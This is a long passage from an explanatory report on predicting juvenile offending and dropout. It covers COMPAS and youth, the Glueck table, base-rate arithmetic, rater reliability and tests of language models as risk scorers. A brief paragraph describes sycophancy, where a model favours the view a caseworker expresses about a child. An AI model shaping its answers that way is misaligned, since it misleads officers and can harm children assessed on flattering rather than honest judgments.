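The experiment has limits as evidence about practice. Another language model scored the answers, though it agreed with a human scorer on whether the code was correct in 104 of 105 answers from newer models. Nobody ran the code or watched an agency use it. The experiment also tested models on writing code, so it is only indirect evidence about what happens when a caseworker asks a model about one child.

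### Risk and blame

Even a perfect estimate of risk would not measure how much a child is to blame, and a child can be high-risk but less blameworthy. Stevenson and Slobogin (2018), in *Algorithmic Risk Assessments and the Double-Edged Sword of Youth*, examined this problem in tools for adult courts. They obtained the scores that COMPAS, a commercial risk tool, had given 4,020 defendants in Broward County, Florida. The company keeps the formula secret, so they used the scores to infer how much each factor mattered. Age alone explained 57 per cent of the variation in the violence score, while criminal history and current charges together explained about 20 per cent. On average, 18-year-olds scored twice as high as 40-year-olds. Some of this difference may come from factors associated with youth that the data did not cover, such as unemployment, but young defendants had much higher scores either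 way.

American law usually treats youth as a reason for leniency. In *Roper v. Simmons* (2005) the Supreme Court barred the death penalty for crimes committed under eighteen, and in *Miller v. Alabama* (2012) it barred mandatory life sentences without parole for the same group. The Court reasoned that young people are less culpable and more likely to reform. Adolescents tend to be impulsive and easily led by friends, which makes them less responsible for their crimes but also more likely to commit them.

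Stevenson and Slobogin compare two invented defendants. James is eighteen and faces a charge of possessing marijuana, with a similar charge pending and one missed court date. Carl is forty, faces a charge of aggravated assault, and has served time, with convictions for armed robbery and selling cocaine. They think COMPAS could well give both the same violence score. They object less to the number than to the label "high risk of violence," which a judge may take as a statement about character. James's age would then count against him morally. They accept that a court concerned with preventing crime might treat youth as raising risk, but argue that youth can never add to blame. They propose telling the judge which factors contributed most to each score. *Young and Dangerous*, a later comment in the Michigan Law Review, describes theirs as the only earlier article to address the subject directly.

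Current age matters less in a youth instrument, because everyone it covers is young, but the age at which a child first got into trouble raises the same conflict. In the Georgia form that Baird and colleagues studied, age at first adjudication and the number of earlier adjudications make up two thirds of the possible points. Their shorter form, built from the Georgia data, adds a point for a boy first adjudicated at fourteen or younger. By the reasoning in *Roper*, a boy who offended at twelve was less to blame than one who offended at sixteen, yet he scores higher. Their version for girls adds points if a single parent raised the girl or if her mother has ever been arrested. These facts may help predict offending, but the girl is not responsible for them.

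The difference matters a great deal at disposition, where a judge may consider both what a child might do and what he deserves, but it hardly matters when a score only determines how often a probation officer visits.

### "Is this boy dangerous?"

A caseworker who types this question about Dean has not specified an outcome. "Dangerous" could mean that he will punch someone again, that police will arrest him for it, or that he will seriously injure somebody. She hasn't given a time period, and another fight is much less likely by the weekend than before he turns eighteen. She also hasn't said whom to compare him with, and Dean may be riskier than most boys in his class but safer than most boys on probation. She hasn't said what the court will do, and his risk may be lower if he stays at the football club under supervision than if he is left to himself.

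A language model can answer anyway, but its answer will involve some choice on each of these points that no one, including the caseworker, can see. Developers of actuarial instruments have recorded outcomes for boys like Dean, whereas the model draws on text, and much of what people write about young offenders concerns those whom police or courts had already noticed. The word "dangerous" can also prompt the model to describe what sort of boy Dean is. If it replies that he shows "a concerning pattern of aggression", the caseworker may read this as a forecast, a judgment of his character or both.

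She could ask instead how likely a fifteen-year-old on probation with Dean's history, living at home with no extra services, is to have a new adjudication for a violent offence within twelve months. The newer models' success with a few sentences of context suggests that this might help, though Zhang and Coston did not test questions of this kind. The answer could still be badly wrong. But if the model gave a figure, someone could record it, do the same for a few hundred other children, and check after a year how many had such an adjudication.

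## Rare outcomes and wrongly flagged children

Even with a clear question and good records, warnings about children can be wrong more often than right when the predicted outcome is rare. The base rate is the share of a group in which the outcome occurs. When it is low, almost none of the children will have the outcome, so a test that wrongly flags only a small fraction of the rest can still produce more false positives than correct warnings. Criminologists argued about this problem for more than two decades, largely over a table meant to identify future delinquents at age six.

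### The Gluecks' table

Sheldon and Eleanor Glueck published their Social Prediction Table in *Unraveling Juvenile Delinquency* (1950). They had compared 500 delinquent boys, almost all from institutions, with 500 Boston schoolboys who had no official record. The boys were between 11 and 17. From about 400 characteristics, the Gluecks chose five concerning family life that separated the two groups well and that they thought were already present before a boy started school. Wedge (1978), in *A Review of the Literature on the Early Identification of Delinquent-Prone Children*, sets out the scoring:

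| Factor | Points for each rating |
|---|---|
| Father's discipline | Firm but kindly 9.3; lax 59.8; overstrict or erratic 72.5 |
| Mother's supervision | Suitable 9.9; fair 57.5; unsuitable 83.2 |
| Father's affection | Warm 33.8; indifferent or hostile 75.9 |
| Mother's affection | Warm 43.1; indifferent or hostile 86.2 |
| Family cohesiveness | Marked 20.6; some 61.3; none 96.9 |

The points for each rating are the percentage of boys with that rating who belonged to the delinquent group, so unsuitable supervision by the mother scores 83.2. An interviewer added up the boy's five numbers, and a total of 250 or more marked him as a potential delinquent. According to the Gluecks, a boy scoring under 200 had 8.2 chances in 100 of becoming delinquent. The chances were 37 in 100 for scores from 200 to 249, 63.5 for 250 to 299, and 89.2 for 300 or more.

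If Dean's home was much the same when he was six, with two affectionate parents, a lax father, unsuitable supervision and some cohesiveness, he would have scored 281.2, which meant a 63.5% chance of delinquency. If the interviewer had judged the family's cohesiveness "marked", he would have scored 240.5 and been classed as a future non-delinquent.

The Harvard Crimson reported in 1963 that, in checks on 350 youngsters, the Glueck Social Prediction Table would have correctly picked out nine in ten at age six as potentially persistent offenders. But Voss (1963), in *The Predictive Efficiency of the Glueck Social Prediction Table*, found that 16 of the 18 studies Eleanor Glueck cited had started with known delinquents and shown that they scored high. A school needs to know what share of high scorers become delinquent, which can be very different. Wedge cites a test at a Dallas clinic in which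 the table picked out 92 per cent of the delinquents but also 77 per cent of the non-delinquents.

Looking backwards also confuses causes with effects. Ernest Burgess, whose method Illinois used for parole, pointed out that a father may be strict or erratic because his son keeps getting into trouble. The father's discipline when the boy is fourteen is poor evidence of how he disciplined him at six.

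### Reiss's objection

In 1951 the sociologist Albert Reiss raised a different problem, that half of the boys in the Gluecks' sample were delinquent, while the figure in the general population was closer to one in ten. He recalculated the table's risk estimates for a population in which 10 per cent were delinquent, and Fergusson, Donnell and colleagues (1975), in *The Prediction of Juvenile Offending*, call the loss of predictive power "quite dramatic".

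The reason is a matter of arithmetic. Let b be the base rate, s the share of future delinquents whom a table flags, and c the share of other children whom it clears. Among all children, a fraction s × b are correctly flagged and a fraction (1 − c) × (1 − b) are wrongly flagged. The share of flagged children who are truly at risk is therefore:

s × b / [s × b + (1 − c) × (1 − b)]

Take a table that is right 90 per cent of the time in both directions, so that s and c are both 0.9, and apply it to 10,000 children:

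| Base rate | Correctly flagged | Wrongly flagged | Share of flagged children truly at risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 4,500 | 500 | 90% |
| 10% | 900 | 900 | 50% |
| 5% | 450 | 950 | 32% |
| 0.1% (one in a thousand) | 9 | 999 | 0.9% |

The tool is equally accurate in every row of the table. Only the share of children with the outcome changes, and when that share is one in a thousand, more than 99 flags in 100 are wrong.

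Where one boy in ten becomes delinquent, the same adjustment lowers the Gluecks' 89.2 chances in 100 to about 48 and Dean's 63.5 to about 16. This assumes that delinquent and other boys elsewhere would score like the two groups in Boston. Wedge reports a similar fall for a questionnaire tested on girls. When half the girls were delinquent, 87 per cent of its flags were correct. That share fell to 63 per cent when 20 per cent of the girls were delinquent, and to 26 per cent when 5 per cent were.

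The base rate also depends on the outcome being predicted. In a study of 9,945 young people in Philadelphia, 35 per cent were arrested at least once by eighteen, but only 6 per cent had five or more recorded offences. A forecast of chronic offending, which matters most to the police, will therefore produce many more false alarms than an equally accurate forecast of any arrest.

The Gluecks and their colleagues defended the half-and-half sample. Labrie (1970) argued in *Verification of the Glueck Protection Table by Mathematical Statistics* that groups of equal size give the most information about which factors distinguish delinquents. This justifies using equal groups to choose the factors, but the resulting percentages still need adjusting before anyone applies them to a school. Critics had also pointed out that a forecast of "not delinquent" for every boy would be right about 90 per cent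 of the time. Sheldon Glueck replied that such a forecast identifies nobody, and accused the critics of confusing "the counting of heads with the weighing of heads". He was right that an agency can't use a forecast that never picks anyone out, but the agency also needs to know how many of the boys it picks out are wrongly flagged.

### Ten years in the Bronx

The New York City Youth Board ran the best-known test of the table. It rated boys who entered first grade in 1952 and 1953 at two public schools, four blocks apart, in high-delinquency parts of the Bronx. Two raters scored each boy's home, usually after a single interview. The Board planned to follow the boys until they turned seventeen. Of the first 223 boys, 131 were Black and 41 Puerto Rican, whereas the Gluecks' sample had included no Black boys. The Board later added more white boys, for a total of about 300.

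The final results looked excellent. Of the 243 boys predicted to stay out of trouble, 236 (97 per cent) did so. Of the 33 predicted to become delinquent, 28 (85 per cent) did.

These predictions came from a later table, not the 1950 one. The 1950 table had flagged 71 of the first 223 boys, including 50 of the 131 Black boys. Staff thought this was too many. They had trouble rating the cohesiveness of one-parent families, and raters often disagreed about parents' affection. After about five years the Board tried shorter tables with two or three of the factors, and the number of flagged boys fell to 37. For the final report it changed the factors again, replacing the father's discipline with the mother's. It also put 25 boys in a separate "even chance" group, which neither percentage includes. Nine of them became delinquent. If the Board had counted these 25 as flagged, 37 of its 58 flags,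 or 64 per cent, would have been right.

Of the 301 boys in the final study, 257 never became delinquent, so the 97 per cent should also be compared with the 85 per cent that anyone would have got right by predicting no delinquency for every boy.

Voss objected that Sheldon Glueck had published interim results without telling readers that a shorter table had replaced the original. He worked out how the original would have done by the time the boys were about fifteen. It had flagged 70 of the boys still in the study, of whom 24 had become delinquent and 46 had not, and it had missed 6 of the 30 delinquents. Voss had to guess how the original table had rated 11 of the boys, but even the guess most favourable to the Gluecks leaves 40 of the 70 flags wrong. The final results came later and cover more boys, so they are not a direct rebuttal. Wedge cites another critic, Alfred Kahn, who argued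 that nobody may change the rules in the middle of a test. The boys were about eleven when the Board changed its table, and the staff could see which of them were getting into trouble. The shorter table may have been better, but showing that would have required testing it on a new group of six-year-olds.

A simpler method, based on teachers' reports of behaviour problems, did about as well as the original table. By the end of third grade, teachers had reported problems in 105 of the 301 boys. One in three of those boys later became delinquent, accounting for 35 of the 44 delinquents in the study. The teachers had up to three more years to observe the boys, but the method did not require interviewing parents about affection.

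Experts also overpredicted delinquency. In the Cambridge-Somerville Youth Study in Massachusetts, a psychiatrist and two prison administrators read case files on boys aged six to twelve in the late 1930s. They predicted delinquency for 305 boys, but about twenty years later 191 of them, or 63 per cent, had no record of it. The experts had often flagged boys from slum neighbourhoods and rarely boys from good ones. Undetected offences may explain some of the apparent mistakes. Fergusson and colleagues ran a much larger test in New Zealand, using behaviour checklists that teachers completed on 5,472 ten-year-old boys. The researchers searched court records for the boys up to age seventeen and concluded that some prediction was possible but of little practical use.

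### Dropout scores in Wisconsin

Schools now use computers to make such forecasts, usually about which pupils will drop out. By 2015, over half of American public schools had some kind of early-warning system. Wisconsin ran one of the largest, the Dropout Early Warning System (DEWS), from 2012 to 2023. It used more than 40 facts about each pupil, including test scores, race, family income and details of the school, to estimate the pupil's chance of graduating from high school on time. Schools saw a label of low, moderate or high risk next to each name. DEWS labelled about 11 per cent of pupils high-risk.

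Perdomo, Britton and colleagues (2023), in *Difficult Lessons on Social Prediction from Wisconsin Public Schools*, compared the risk labels of about 215,000 eighth-graders with whether they later graduated on time. Nearly 97 per cent of the low-risk pupils did, compared with 83 per cent of the moderate-risk pupils and just under 70 per cent of the high-risk pupils. The labels therefore separated pupils into groups with meaningfully different graduation rates, but a prediction that a high-risk pupil would not graduate on time was wrong about seven times in ten.

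Much of that error came from the design. The system labelled pupils high-risk when their estimated chance of graduating was below roughly 75 per cent, so a pupil with a 70 per cent chance got the label despite being likely to graduate. The estimates were also consistently too pessimistic. Such a cut-off makes sense for deciding whom a counsellor should see first, but a teacher who sees only a red mark beside a name could easily assume the pupil will probably drop out.

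Perdomo and colleagues then asked whether schools needed scores for individual pupils. They trained two models on about 160,000 pupils. One used all the available data, including data on each pupil, while the other used only facts about the school and district, such as its size, average test scores and local incomes. They tested both on 40,000 other pupils and looked at the 11 per cent whom each model rated most at risk. Of the pupils flagged using individual data, 61 per cent graduated on time, compared with 68 per cent of those flagged using only school and district facts. For every 100 pupils flagged, the model with individual data therefore identified only about seven more who would not graduate on time.

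Perdomo and colleagues argue that this gap hardly matters for allocating help, because pupils in both groups have plenty of room to improve. Their argument depends on the help working equally well for both groups, and they had no direct evidence that it does. The school-level method also misses struggling pupils in successful schools. But it can lead to smaller classes or better buildings, and it makes no forecast about any particular child. The method suits Wisconsin well because five of the state's more than 500 high schools produce a tenth of its dropouts. Perdomo and colleagues warn against assuming that the result holds in a place as different as New York City.

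### A violent essay

The same arithmetic applies when a teacher pastes a pupil's violent story into a chatbot and asks whether the pupil is a threat. Nobody knows what share of pupils who write such stories go on to attack someone, but it is surely tiny. If it were one in a thousand, and the model correctly classified 90 per cent of the pupils who would attack and 90 per cent of those who would not, fewer than one warning in 100 would be correct, as in the last row of the table above. If the model classified 99 per cent of each group correctly, about ten warnings in eleven would still be wrong.

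The teacher can improve these odds, because she will paste in only a story that worries her, and she may have good reasons to worry. If one in 50 of the pupils who worried her this much were dangerous, about one warning in six would be right at 90 per cent accuracy. The facts that raise the odds, such as a named target or a gun at home, are mostly not in the story, and the model has them only if she types them in. *Uncovering Hidden Violent Tendencies in LLMs*, a 2025 paper on language models and violence prevention, warns that such models are limited in interpreting offline context and the nuances of how people talk about conflict.

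Tests of whether language models account for base rates have had mixed results. *CogBias* (2026), which measures thinking errors in language models, cites earlier research in which GPT-4, a model from 2023, neglected base rates about as often as people do. It also cites evidence that models, like people, do better with plain counts such as "10 in 10,000" than with percentages. *Large Language Models Exhibit Human-Like Bayesian Hypocrisy* (2026) reports that two newer models used base rates quite accurately when asked to reason about a case, but judged a person who reasoned the same way to be incompetent and immoral. If that carried over to schools, a model might correctly work out that a pupil was very probably harmless and still criticise a teacher who reached that conclusion from the same numbers.

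Neither work tested judgments about children's essays, and there appears to be no published test that did. Some tests are also less relevant to the problem than their labels suggest. For example, *Behavioral Economics of AI* (2026) presents the Linda puzzle as a test of base-rate neglect, but the puzzle contains no base rate. It describes Linda as an outspoken philosophy graduate and asks whether she is more likely to be a bank teller or a bank teller who is also a feminist.

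The teacher's question doesn't include a base rate either, so the model has to supply one. A current model can do the arithmetic easily, but finding an accurate base rate is harder. Newspapers report the violent writings of pupils who went on to kill, and almost nobody publishes the harmless ones, so the model's training text probably overstates the danger, as the Gluecks' half-delinquent sample did. A model may also advise the teacher to take every violent story to the school counsellor. She would then never miss an attacker who had written one, but the advice would be the same for every pupil who wrote such a story, so it would not help her judge this one.

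### Does a wrong flag do any harm?

Wedge offers a reasonable defense of early prediction despite its false alarms. He argues that flags usually rest on real problems, such as trouble at home or at school, so a child who gets help after a false alarm may still benefit. If help is cheap and delinquency is expensive, many false alarms are worth accepting. He also found little firm evidence that being labelled makes children delinquent. By the time children come to official notice, teachers and classmates have often labelled them informally for years.

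The Wisconsin evidence partly supports him. Perdomo and colleagues compared pupils whose scores fell just on either side of the line between moderate and high risk. These pupils were almost identical apart from the label, so a difference in their graduation rates was probably due to it. The high-risk label raised on-time graduation by an estimated 5 percentage points, with an uncertainty range from a 2-point fall to a 12-point rise. The Markup, a technology news organisation, had reported from the unpublished findings in *Takeaways from Our Investigation into Wisconsin's Racially Inequitable Dropout Algorithm* (2023) that the label had no effect. The published estimate is consistent with a useful benefit and makes a large harm to graduation unlikely.

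But graduation is only one outcome. Pupils told The Markup that the high-risk labels were stigmatising and discouraging, and staff said they had received little training in how the predictions were made. In The Markup's *We're Not Living a Predicted Life* (2023), Black students describe their shock at learning in their junior year that the state had been scoring them and that their race had been a factor in the score. It is also unknown what help the flagged pupils received. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) notes that Wisconsin gave schools no firm rules for acting on the scores and did not systematically record what they did. Perdomo and colleagues describe a randomised trial of early-warning systems in 73 Midwestern schools, in which chronic absence fell slightly after a year but suspensions and low grades did not change.

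The defence also assumes that a flag leads only to help, but that depends on who receives it. The Montreal study that Vincent and colleagues cite suggests that even minor contact with the juvenile justice system may do harm. A list of at-risk pupils can reach the police, as in Pasco County, Florida, where the sheriff's office used school records to pick out children who might become offenders. If a false alarm leads to a visit from a deputy instead of tutoring, the argument that it does little harm fails.

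When the help really is harmless, schools may not need a forecast to offer it. Kahn asked why agencies should look for future delinquents when they could look for children who need help now. A boy who cannot read needs a reading teacher whether or not he will later commit a crime. The pupil who wrote the violent story may be frightened, angry or just fond of horror films, and his teacher can ask him about it without first deciding whether he is dangerous.

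## Whether different assessors reach the same answer

Calculations of false alarms assume that a test gives a child the same result whoever applies it, but one probation officer may rate Dean moderate risk while a colleague rates him low on the same facts. Inter-rater reliability is the extent to which different assessors give the same case the same rating. If it is poor, a child's risk level depends partly on who filled in the form. Good reliability does not guarantee accuracy, because assessors can agree and all be wrong.

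### Agreement and chance

The simplest measure is percent agreement, the share of cases on which assessors give the same rating. It makes a form look better than it is, because assessors agree on many cases by luck, especially when most children fall into one category. Suppose two officers rate the same 100 children and each calls 70 of them low risk:

| | Second officer: low | Second officer: high | Total |
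|---|---|---|---|
| First officer: low | 60 | 10 | 70 |
| First officer: high | 10 | 20 | 30 |
| Total | 70 | 30 | 100 |

They agree on 80 children. But if each had handed out the same number of ratings at random, both would have said "low" for 49 per cent of the children (0.7 × 0.7) and "high" for 9 per cent (0.3 × 0.3), so they would have agreed on 58 per cent anyway. Cohen's kappa corrects for this. With P as the observed agreement and C as the agreement expected by chance:

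kappa = (P − C) / (1 − C) = (0.80 − 0.58) / (1 − 0.58) ≈ 0.52

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce. On a widely used scale, 0.41 to 0.60 is moderate agreement and anything above 0.80 is almost perfect. If two officers would agree on half of the children by chance, agreeing on four in five gives a kappa of 0.60, which is only moderate.

Correcting for chance agreement, as kappa does, matters most when high ratings are rare. If two officers each rate five of the same 100 children as high risk, but no child is rated high risk by both, they agree on 90 per cent of the children and their kappa is about −0.05.

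Kappa also has weaknesses. It can be low when one category is very common, even if assessors seldom disagree, and it usually treats a split between low and high as no worse than one between low and moderate. For total scores and ordered levels, researchers often use the intraclass correlation coefficient (ICC), which counts large disagreements more heavily than small ones. The ICC approaches 1 when nearly all the variation in scores comes from differences between the children rather than between the assessors.

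### Ten young people on video

Baird and colleagues tested reliability by having staff at each site score the same ten young people on the site's own form. The six boys and four girls were aged 13 to 18. Staff watched a recorded interview with each of them, read a file with the offence history and other facts, and had four weeks to finish. Between 5 and 69 workers per site completed the test, and one or more local experts scored the cases as an answer key. For percent agreement, the researchers counted the workers who chose the most common risk level for each case. Some of the results were:

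| Form | Workers choosing the most common level | Workers matching the expert | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|
| Solano County, boys | 92% | 92% | 0.78 |
| Solano County, girls | 84% | 83% | 0.65 |
| Virginia | 85% | 79% | 0.61 |
| Arizona courts | 82% | 79% | 0.56 |
| Florida | 77% | 68% | 0.50 |
| Oregon | 77% | 62% | 0.46 |
| YLS/CMI, Nebraska probation | 79% | 39% | 0.42 |
| YLS/CMI, Arkansas | 75% | 68% | 0.33 |

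All of these forms reached the 75 per cent agreement that Baird and colleagues had set as a minimum, but their kappas ranged from good to only fair. Nebraska's probation officers agreed with one another slightly more often than Florida's staff did, yet their kappa was lower, probably because they put more cases into the same level. The Nebraska officers also matched the local expert only 39 per cent of the time. Either 26 officers had learned to make the same scoring errors or the expert was mistaken, and the test cannot show which.

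Baird and colleagues concluded that Solano County's pair of forms, Virginia's assessment and the one Arizona's courts use did well on every measure, although Arizona's kappa is only moderate. Georgia's form also reached 92 per cent agreement, with a kappa of 0.80, but software had filled in the two items on earlier adjudications that account for most of its points. With only ten cases, one ambiguous case can shift a site's figures considerably. The Arkansas staff worked with young people in custody but scored interviews with young people on probation, which may have lowered their result.

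Workers agreed most on past offences and the child's age at first contact with the system. They agreed least on items such as parental supervision, positive friendships, disruptive behaviour at school and whether the child thinks about consequences. They also tended to agree less on items with more possible answers. Georgia's form gave five options for remorse, including "suspect no" and "suspect yes", and 35 of its 56 items fell below 75 per cent agreement. Yes-or-no items look better partly because the researchers measured agreement as the share of workers who chose the most common answer, which is always at least half when there are only two options.

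Assessors will agree on Dean's earlier probation, and school records can settle the truancy. But at least half of his 13 crosses on the YLS/CMI depend on the officer's judgment, including weak supervision, poor frustration tolerance and whether he could make better use of his time. An officer who left out any four of the judgment items would score him 9, which is low risk.

### Researchers and working officers

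Published studies often report much higher reliability. *The Use of the SAVRY and YLS/CMI in Adolescent Court Proceedings* (Urquhart and Viljoen, 2014) cites ICCs of 0.81 to 0.97 for SAVRY totals and 0.72 to 0.95 for the final judgment of low, moderate or high risk. At Baird's three YLS/CMI sites, the ICCs were 0.67 to 0.80 for total scores and 0.54 to 0.62 for risk levels.

Those are different forms, so part of the gap may come from the instruments. Results for the YLS/CMI alone are less consistent. SBU's *Characteristics of included studies* (2019), an appendix to a review by a Swedish government agency, lists five studies in which research teams scored the full form. Their ICCs for total scores ranged from 0.63 to 0.97, each based on only 10 to 31 cases. Most of the listed studies in which court staff or clinicians did the scoring give no reliability figure. In an American study that does,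 juvenile court officers reached 0.84 for total scores and 0.71 for risk levels over 61 cases. They had attended a two-day workshop and then scored three practice cases over two months.

That study suggests that training explains part of the gap. Time probably explains some of the rest. Staff at Baird's sites estimated that the YLS/CMI took them between 56 and 82 minutes. An officer with a full caseload may not have that long, while a research assistant has few other duties. Missing files also matter, because two researchers scoring one file have identical information, whereas one officer on a case may have the school report while another is still waiting for it. Baird and colleagues avoided this problem by giving everyone the same recordings and documents, so everyday agreement at their sites was probably lower than the table shows.

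Workers without a scored form also disagree a great deal. Nordmo, Wilkins and Nordmo (2025), in *Unwanted variability in child welfare decision-making*, asked 49 Norwegian child welfare workers to rate the care in ten invented cases from 1 (severe neglect) to 9 (normal care). Their ratings had a reliability of 0.50 on a statistic that, like kappa, corrects for chance. About a quarter of the disagreement arose because some workers were stricter overall than others. The rest was less consistent, as when a worker was harsher than a colleague on one case and more lenient on the next. Wilkins and Benett (2025), in *Making Accurate Judgements in Child Welfare*, report how well 581 social workers in England predicted what would follow 12 real referrals. On an error scale from 0 (perfect) to 2, the best worker scored 0.22 and the worst 1.55. Workers answered only about 36 questions on average, so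 luck accounts for some of that spread.

### Why a chatbot's answers vary

If every officer in a department used the same chatbot, they could still get different answers about Dean. A language model calculates which words are likely to come next and then usually picks one of them at random. A setting called temperature controls how often it picks less likely words. Researchers can set the temperature near zero to reduce this variation, but people using an ordinary chat window generally cannot.

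The best measurement from child welfare suggests that a language model answers simple questions consistently. Perron, Stoll and colleagues (2026), in *Validation of a Small Language Model for DSM-5 Substance Category Classification*, ran a model twice at low temperature over about 15,000 investigation records from a Midwestern state. The two runs agreed on whether the family had a substance problem in 99.1 per cent of records, and on particular substances in 92.1 to 97.1 per cent. These figures are not corrected for chance agreement, which inflates them for rarely used drugs.

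Harder judgments vary more. Much of the evidence comes from AI developers, who use language models as judges to grade other models' answers. In *The Coin Flip Judge* (2026), a judge's verdicts at a temperature of 1 matched across runs 86 per cent of the time. In *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026), a model called Luna graded 82 answers twice and gave the same verdict on 71. *Behind Aggregate Scores* (2026) reports that 21.2 per cent of outcomes changed between otherwise identical runs, though the researchers had chosen two almost evenly matched models, which makes changes more likely.

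*Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* also tested Jev, a specialised model that attaches a probability to each verdict. Over five runs, Jev changed about 3 per cent of its verdicts on chemistry answers, all on answers to which it gave nearly even odds. The case of a boy who threw a bad punch but has a good coach is also close, so a model's verdict on it might change between runs too.

The wording of the question also matters. In *JEV-as-a-Judge* (2026), Jev changed none of its decisions over 96 identical requests, but changed 4 of 48 after researchers rephrased the grading instructions. *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (2026) tested judges on translated and paraphrased text. The judges were most consistent on features visible in the text, such as whether an answer contained a warning, and least consistent on cultural sensitivity. Baird's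 workers were similarly more consistent on offence records than on attitudes.

The order in which answers are presented can also affect the verdict. When *JEV-as-a-Judge* presented the same four candidate answers in four different orders, Jev chose the same one every time for 87 of 100 questions. *The Coin Flip Judge* found that judges can favour whichever answer comes first, and that repeating the question and taking the majority verdict does not remove this bias. Verdicts given with high confidence can also be unstable. For Qwen3.5, one of the models in *JEV-as-a-Judge*, 70 per cent of the verdicts that flipped had a confidence of at least 90 per cent. None of GPT-6's flipped verdicts had confidence that high.

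An officer decides which facts to give the model and in what order. One might type in the punch, the street fights and the friends with police records, while another adds the football club and the parents. The model would then receive two different descriptions of the same boy. No published experiment appears to have varied the selection of facts about a child in this way, but the effect could easily be larger than the random variation between runs.

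The officer's own opinion can also get into the question. "I'm worried that Dean is getting more violent" can lead to a different answer from "Dean seems like a decent kid who lost his temper". Models tend to favour the view a user expresses, which researchers call sycophancy. Nobody appears to have measured how much this changes answers about individual children. If the effect is strong, two officers who disagree about Dean could each get an answer that supports their own view.

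Finally, the model may change. Qi, Perron and colleagues (2025) warn in *Small Models Achieve Large Language Model Performance* that a company can alter or withdraw a commercial model without notice, so an agency's test of last year's version may not apply to this year's. They recommend models that agencies run on their own computers and update only when they choose. Their warning is not based on measurements, but the problem affects even specialists. The researchers who tested Jev requested "the latest version" and, in their main runs, did not record which version answered.

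Ratings can vary more between different companies' models than between repeated runs of the same model. In *AI Chatbot Suicide Risk Detection and Response* (2026), models rated chatbot conversations about suicide risk on a fixed rubric. Each model's reliability over five runs was between 0.92 and 0.98, while reliability across four different models was 0.78.

### What a fixed list of questions does

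The questions on a form are set before anyone meets the child. The YLS/CMI covers leisure for every child, so an officer has to consider Dean's football even if she wouldn't have thought of it. If she leaves a fact out of a conversation with a chatbot, no blank shows that it is missing. A form also lets researchers trace a disagreement to a particular item. Baird and colleagues could report that workers disagreed about parental supervision, and an agency could then rewrite that item or retrain its staff.

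Fixed questions alone do not produce agreement. Six months after their first test, Nordmo and colleagues had 44 workers rate the same ten cases again, this time on separate concerns such as drug misuse, violence and parents' mental health. Averaging those ratings gave a reliability of 0.54, not a statistically significant improvement on the earlier 0.50. The workers were still choosing a number from 1 to 9 for how worried they were, with little guidance on what a 6 meant. Clear definitions do not fully solve the problem either. Oregon's form explicitly defines each risk factor, but its kappa was only 0.46.

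### Giving the form to the model

An agency could give a language model Dean's file and the 42 items and have it score each one, instead of asking a chatbot for its opinion of him. Every child would then be assessed on the same questions, with one fixed prompt instead of each officer's own wording. There appears to be no published study comparing a language model with trained officers on the YLS/CMI or the SAVRY, but researchers have tested models on similar tasks.

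Models do well on concrete facts. Qi and colleagues used summaries of child maltreatment investigations in Michigan to test a model small enough to run on an agency's own machines. It agreed with the existing labels at a kappa of 0.93 to 0.96 on substance problems, opioids and firearms. On domestic violence, which requires more interpretation, its kappa was 0.74, while the human coders who originally labelled those cases had agreed with one another at 0.84. The opioid and firearm labels came from programs that searched for listed words, so on those two topics the kappa measures agreement with a word search more than with a trained rater.

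Perron and colleagues compared their model with a human reviewer on seven kinds of drug. Kappa was between 0.94 and 1.00 for alcohol, cannabis, opioids, stimulants and sedatives, but fell to 0.63 for hallucinogens and 0.42 for inhalants. In one file, the model took "acid" to mean LSD when it referred to a chemical used to prepare crack cocaine. Because hallucinogen use is rare in these families, a few such misreadings made up a large share of the positive results, the same base-rate problem that affected the Gluecks' table.

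Attitudes are harder for models to judge, as they are for people. In *Reasoning Language Models for complex assessments tasks* (2026), Stoll, Perron and colleagues had models read child protection reports from Zurich and judge whether each parent had failed to cooperate with social workers. The largest model matched the experts' verdict 89 per cent of the time overall, 93 per cent for mothers and 85 per cent for fathers. The two experts also found fathers harder to assess, about whom social workers tend to write less.

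They reached a consensus verdict by discussing the cases on which they had differed. Such a consensus can hide how uncertain the judgments were. For example, in *Conduct Under Pressure* (2026), a study of how language models respond when users push back, agreement among the human coders was only 0.46 until one person ruled on their disagreements, which raised it to 0.79. The study attributes most of that gain to the consistency of the person making the rulings.

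The test closest to a youth risk form had a weaker result. *Large language model performance versus human expert ratings* (Thomas, Elyoseph and colleagues, 2025) used 100 conversations from a crisis text line for young people. Four experts and Mixtral, an open model that is now several generations old, scored each conversation on a fixed suicide-risk form. Setting the temperature to zero made the model more consistent, but its agreement with the experts was only moderate, and it did badly on some of the most important clinical items. Thomas and colleagues would limit such models to a first screening. A current model might do better, but the test would have to be repeated to find out.

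Models can also agree with one another more than people do and still give harsher ratings. Farber (2025), in *Human Experts and AI Models in Offender Risk Assessment*, gave ten invented adult cases to three criminologists and three chatbots. Both groups used the framework of the HCR-20, a structured form for assessing violence risk, but the chatbots did not have its manual. The chatbots' ICC was 0.79 and the criminologists' was 0.56. The chatbots' average rating was 3.4 on a five-point scale, against 2.8 for the criminologists. The chatbots gave more weight to past violence, while the criminologists gave more to recent improvement. That difference would be worrying in assessments of teenagers, who change quickly. The study is small and its figures need caution. For instance, it reports that 15 per cent of 30 human ratings were "low", which would be 4.5 ratings.

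A model's score also depends on who wrote the file. If two officers interviewed Dean separately, they would produce two different files, and a perfectly consistent model could give him two different scores. Perron's 15,000 repeated records do not test this, because the model read the same text both times.

Scoring item by item at least makes the answers easier to check. Perron and colleagues required their model to copy the phrases that supported each classification. About 93 per cent of the phrases appeared word for word in the file, and the reviewer judged 90.5 per cent of them valid evidence for the drug in question. If a model put a cross against Dean's supervision at home and cited "sets curfew, not kept", his officer could find the line in her notes and decide whether it justified the cross.

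## How accurate the predictions are

After reliability, the other main test of an instrument is predictive validity, or how well its scores match what later happens. A form can rank children correctly by risk and still misstate how high their risk is, so researchers test the ranking and the risk estimates separately.

### Order and size

Suppose two forms each estimate ten children's chances of a new adjudication within a year, and four of the children then have one:

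| Child | Form A | Form B | New adjudication |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 50% | No |
| 2 | 10% | 55% | Yes |
| 3 | 20% | 60% | No |
| 4 | 30% | 65% | No |
| 5 | 35% | 70% | No |
| 6 | 40% | 75% | Yes |
| 7 | 50% | 80% | No |
| 8 | 60% | 85% | Yes |
| 9 | 70% | 90% | No |
| 10 | 80% | 95% | Yes |

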